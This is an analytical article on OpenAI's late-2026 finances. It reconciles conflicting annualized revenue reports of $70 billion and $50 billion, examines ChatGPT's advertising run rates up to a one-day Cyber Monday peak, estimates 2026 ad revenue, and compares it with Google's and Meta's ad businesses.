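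## October to December 2026: OpenAI's corrected revenue and the $3 billion Cyber Monday figure

ChatGPT's advertising reached an annual pace of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026. That was three times the run rate OpenAI had announced on 31 August and 30 times the one from March. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, gave the figure at an Axios conference on 3 December and said it came from one day's sales. Ads had reached a $2 billion pace less than a month before.

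OpenAI's total revenue had also grown since March, but press reports in the autumn differed on whether it was $70 billion or $50 billion a year. The lower figure is the better one to compare the ads with, and by that measure ads made up about 4% of OpenAI's revenue in early November, ten times their share in March.

### $40 billion, $70 billion, $50 billion

By mid-August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about to pass $40 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), which credits Bloomberg. It had been $25 billion in February. On 29 September, Axios reported that annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion after growing more than 70% since the start of July. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the figure had been approaching only $50 billion at the end of September.

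Most accounts attribute the $20 billion gap to the difference between gross and net revenue, which also matters for Google's payments to its partners. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so somebody "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method.

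An ordinary commission would not explain a gap that large. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If OpenAI had made all its sales through partners on those terms and its $50 billion were the remaining 84%, the gross figure would still be less than $60 billion. The $70 billion must therefore include sales from which OpenAI books little or nothing. One likely example is Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, its cloud service. OpenAI stopped receiving a share of those sales around April, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

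The simpler mistake of applying a full quarter's growth to a mid-quarter figure may have contributed. Dina also recounts a report that the $70 billion was one unnamed investor's estimate, made after Friar said that the run rate had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. August's $40 billion multiplied by 1.7 is $68 billion, or "nearly $70 billion", but the $40 billion was a mid-August figure that already included about half of the quarter's growth. Nobody has confirmed that the investor calculated it this way, but the result is very close to the number that Axios published.

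Reports also conflict on whether OpenAI ever used the higher figure. Reuters reported that the company had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event, while a source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

Quarterly revenue supports the $50 billion figure. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $26.8 billion annualized, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. If annualized revenue grew 70% over the next three months to $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June, slightly above the second-quarter average, as expected for a growing company. If it grew 70% to $70 billion, it was about $41 billion at the end of June, more than 50% above that average. That would have required extraordinarily fast growth in May and June, yet second-quarter revenue was only 18% higher than first-quarter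 revenue.

### Two months without growth

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, the Wall Street Journal's sources said. One of them said this was 20% below what the company had hoped for, which was presumably about $62 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

That fits the forecast OpenAI gave investors in early October, which Bloomberg reported as at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Growth at a constant monthly rate from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December would reach $62.6 billion at the end of November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) instead applies the 20% shortfall to the company's performance over the quarter, which would be a different measure.

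The Journal's sources blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's new flagship model. This can only be part of the reason, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.2 until 17 November. A billing mistake also gave most users an unintended discount on the new models until about 25 November, according to *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, a TechCrunch article reposted by Ammon News. The discount may have held back sales of extra credits for a week.

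In response to the report, an OpenAI spokesman told the Journal that advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that cybersecurity offered new commercial opportunities. The company also cited these two newer businesses to Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

The spokesman was right about the ads, but they were too small to change the total. If ads grew at a steady percentage rate from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion in early November, their run rate was about $1.4 billion at the end of September. The increase after that was $0.6 billion, or roughly 1% of OpenAI's revenue, which rounding to "about $50 billion" could easily hide. Ads contributed more over the longer period from February to November, when they provided about $2 billion, or 8%, of the $25 billion increase in OpenAI's total run rate.

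Ad revenue is even smaller relative to OpenAI's losses. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion for the latest quarter. A full year of ad revenue at the Cyber Monday pace would cover about 20 days of those losses.

### The share of revenue that comes from ads

The percentage depends heavily on which total goes underneath.

| Ad run rate | Total annualized revenue | Ads as a share |
|---|---|---|
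| March, $0.1 billion | $25 billion (February) | 0.4% |
| End of August, $1 billion | $25 billion (February) | 4.0% |
| End of August, $1 billion | $40 billion (mid-August) | 2.5% |
| Early November, $2 billion | $50 billion (September to November) | 4.0% |
| Early November, $2 billion | $70 billion (the grossed-up figure) | 2.9% |
| Cyber Monday, $3 billion | $50 billion (September to November) | 6.0% |
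| Cyber Monday, $3 billion | $70 billion (the grossed-up figure) | 4.3% |

Advertising's share of OpenAI's revenue rose from 0.4% to 2.5% and then to 4%, based on revenue totals from around the same dates as the ad figures. Using February's total throughout would put the share at 4% in August and 12% by Cyber Monday. Ad revenue grew twentyfold between March and early November, while OpenAI's total revenue doubled.

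The $50 billion is the better total because it is closer to what OpenAI would report. Most of the extra $20 billion is money that customers pay to Microsoft and other partners, and OpenAI can't spend it. The grossed-up figure is useful for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but it understates the share of revenue that comes from OpenAI's own businesses, including ads.

The earlier totals have a similar but smaller problem. August's $40 billion included revenue that OpenAI used to receive from Azure sales, a person with knowledge of the figure told The Information. February's $25 billion probably did too, since OpenAI was still receiving the payments then. Without that revenue, ads would have been slightly more than 0.4% of the total in March and slightly more than 2.5% in August.

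OpenAI also calculates its total revenue differently from the $3 billion Cyber Monday figure, which is one day's ad sales multiplied by 365. Landymore reports that OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions over a month or a quarter and adds a projection of a year's customer usage, based on recent usage. The 6% therefore compares an unusually good day for ads with a smoothed figure for the whole company. The 4% is a better guide to advertising's share of revenue, though Friar did not say what period the $2 billion covered.

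### What happened on Cyber Monday

Friar said she didn't want to "oversell" the number, because it reflected a single day, and that "it will take a bit for that to become a steady run rate".

ChatGPT's ads brought in $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, 30 November, which is about $3 billion when multiplied by 365. They were bringing in $5.5 million a day in early November, when the annual pace was $2 billion, and about $274,000 a day in late March.

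Some coverage did not make clear that the $3 billion rate applied only to Cyber Monday. 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, told South Korean readers that ChatGPT's ads had reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, without mentioning Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) mentions the shopping day and warns that the pace may not last, but readers could still think that ad revenue stayed at that pace afterwards. TechCrunch more accurately reported Friar's remarks as describing a new one-day high for ad sales.

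Cyber Monday is about the least typical day OpenAI could have chosen. Brands spend more on advertising for it and compete for the same ad space, which raises both prices and the number of ads sold.

ChatGPT's ad sales on Cyber Monday were 50% above the early November pace, and ordinary growth could explain some of that. The ad run rate doubled in about 66 days between 31 August and early November. If it had kept growing at that speed, it would have reached $2.6 billion by 30 November, and Cyber Monday would have added only about 15%. If growth had stopped in early November, Cyber Monday would account for the whole increase. The underlying pace at the end of November was therefore probably between $2 billion and $2.6 billion, or 4% to 5% of OpenAI's revenue.

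Sensor Tower estimates that retailers accounted for 21% of US ad spending on ChatGPT in August. If their share was the same in early November, and they alone caused the jump, they must have spent about 3.4 times as much on Cyber Monday as on a normal day. That is plausible for one of the busiest days of online shopping, but a smaller increase in retail spending combined with continued growth could also explain the jump.

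Part of the autumn's growth must have come from new markets. EconoTimes reports that ChatGPT had expanded to 89 countries by August, but OpenAI counted just over 40 countries with ads at the end of that month and 63 in late September. If the EconoTimes figure refers to countries with ads, it is probably from a later date. According to 박, OpenAI plans to extend the ads further.

Growth was also slowing. The run rate doubled about every 48 days between late March and the end of August, but the next doubling took about 66 days, even though the holiday season was approaching and ads were appearing in more countries.

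### An estimate of ad revenue for 2026

OpenAI has not published its ad revenue for any period and is unlikely to do so before it files for a stock market listing. TechCrunch expects it to wait until it can show better growth. But the four announced run rates allow a rough estimate of its 2026 ad revenue.

The calculation assumes that sales grew by a steady percentage each day between one announced figure and the next. For a run rate that rises from *a* to *b* over a number of days, the revenue is then:

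revenue = (b − a) ÷ ln(b ÷ a) × (days ÷ 365)

The fraction (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*) is the average run rate over the period. It is lower than the midpoint between *a* and *b* because steady percentage growth adds most of the dollars near the end. For growth from $0.1 billion to $1 billion, for example, the midpoint is $0.55 billion, but the average is $0.39 billion.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate, $ billion | Days | Estimated revenue, $ million |
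|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | 0 to 0.1 | 45 | 6 |
| 26 March to 31 August | 0.1 to 1 | 158 | 169 |
| 31 August to 5 November | 1 to 2 | 66 | 261 |
| 5 to 30 November | 2 to 3 | 25 | 169 |
| 30 November to 31 December | 3 throughout | 31 | 255 |
| Total | | 325 | 860 |

The first row assumes linear growth from zero, since percentage growth can't start from zero. The 5 November date is a guess based on Friar's "less than a month". Moving it a week either way changes the total by only about $20 million.

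The last two rows matter more because they are calculated as if Cyber Monday were a normal day in a growing business. If ads instead stayed at the $2 billion pace from 5 November to the end of the year, the total would be about $740 million. The actual total will probably be between those cases, since holiday shopping continues for several weeks after Cyber Monday and then drops sharply. A reasonable estimate for the year is about $800 million.

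That is about a third of OpenAI's $2.5 billion target for the year. Even if December sales grew from the Cyber Monday level as fast as sales did in September and October, the year's total would be only about $0.9 billion. To reach the target, OpenAI would have to earn about $61 million a day from ads throughout December, more than seven times the Cyber Monday figure. Nate Elliott of EMARKETER was right to dismiss the target after the August announcement.

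OpenAI is nevertheless likely to beat its 2026 target of $30 billion in total revenue. EconoTimes puts the company's current projection at about $35 billion, and the quarterly figures add up to about the same amount. OpenAI took in $12.4 billion in the first half. Landymore's figure of 50% growth between the second and third quarters implies about $10 billion for the third, and a fourth quarter at the $50 billion annual pace would bring in $12.5 billion.

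By these figures, ads will provide about 2.3% of OpenAI's revenue for the year, compared with 8.3% under the original targets. Subscriptions and sales to businesses grew faster than OpenAI had planned and advertising grew more slowly, though the spokesman's reply to the Journal might suggest the opposite. The 2.3% is well below the 4% for early November because it covers the whole year, including months with few or no ads.

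### Google and Meta again

The new run rates change the March comparison. The table below repeats it and adds both companies' ad revenue for the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four.

| Compared with | Amount, $ billion | March, $0.1 billion | Early November, $2 billion | Cyber Monday, $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ad revenue in 2025 | 294.7 | 0.034% | 0.68% | 1.0% |
| Meta's ad revenue in 2025 | 196.2 | 0.051% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
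| Google's ad revenue, second quarter of 2026 × 4 | 326.5 | 0.031% | 0.61% | 0.92% |
| Meta's ad revenue, second quarter of 2026 × 4 | 237.5 | 0.042% | 0.84% | 1.3% |
| Increase in Google's ad revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 30.1 | 0.33% | 6.6% | 10% |
| Increase in Meta's ad revenue, 2024 to 2025 | 35.5 | 0.28% | 5.6% | 8.5% |

The time Google needs to sell as much advertising as ChatGPT would in a year rose from three hours in March to two and a half days at the early November pace and 3.7 days at the Cyber Monday pace. Meta needed 3.7 days for the early November amount and 5.6 days for the Cyber Monday one. (These times all use 2025 revenue.)

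The last column overstates ChatGPT's relative size because it compares a peak shopping day with a full year or a spring quarter. It would be fairer to use the holiday quarter for every company. If Google's and Meta's ad sales grow as fast as they did in the second quarter, by 14% and 27%, they will reach about $94 billion and $74 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, or roughly $1.02 billion a day for Google and $800 million for Meta.

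ChatGPT's $8.2 million in ad revenue on Cyber Monday was 0.8% of Google's projected daily average and 1.0% of Meta's. The true percentages for 30 November were probably lower, since advertisers also spend more than usual on Google and Meta on Cyber Monday.

At the early November pace, a year of ChatGPT ads would bring in 6.6% as much revenue as Google added in 2025, up from a third of 1% at the March pace. The November pace equals about $2 a year per weekly user, far below Meta's $66 per daily user.

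In June, David Dugan repeated OpenAI's target of $100 billion a year in ad revenue by the end of the decade, according to investingLive (2026). To reach it, ad revenue would have to grow 50-fold from the early November run rate, or 33-fold from Cyber Monday's.

The dollar gap with Google was also still widening, though more slowly. ChatGPT's run rate rose by $1 billion in the 66 days to early November. In the second quarter, Google's annualized ad revenue had been rising by about $41 billion a year, or $7.4 billion every 66 days. At that rate, Google was adding about seven times as much as ChatGPT, down from 19 times over the five months to August and 37 times during the first weeks of the pilot.
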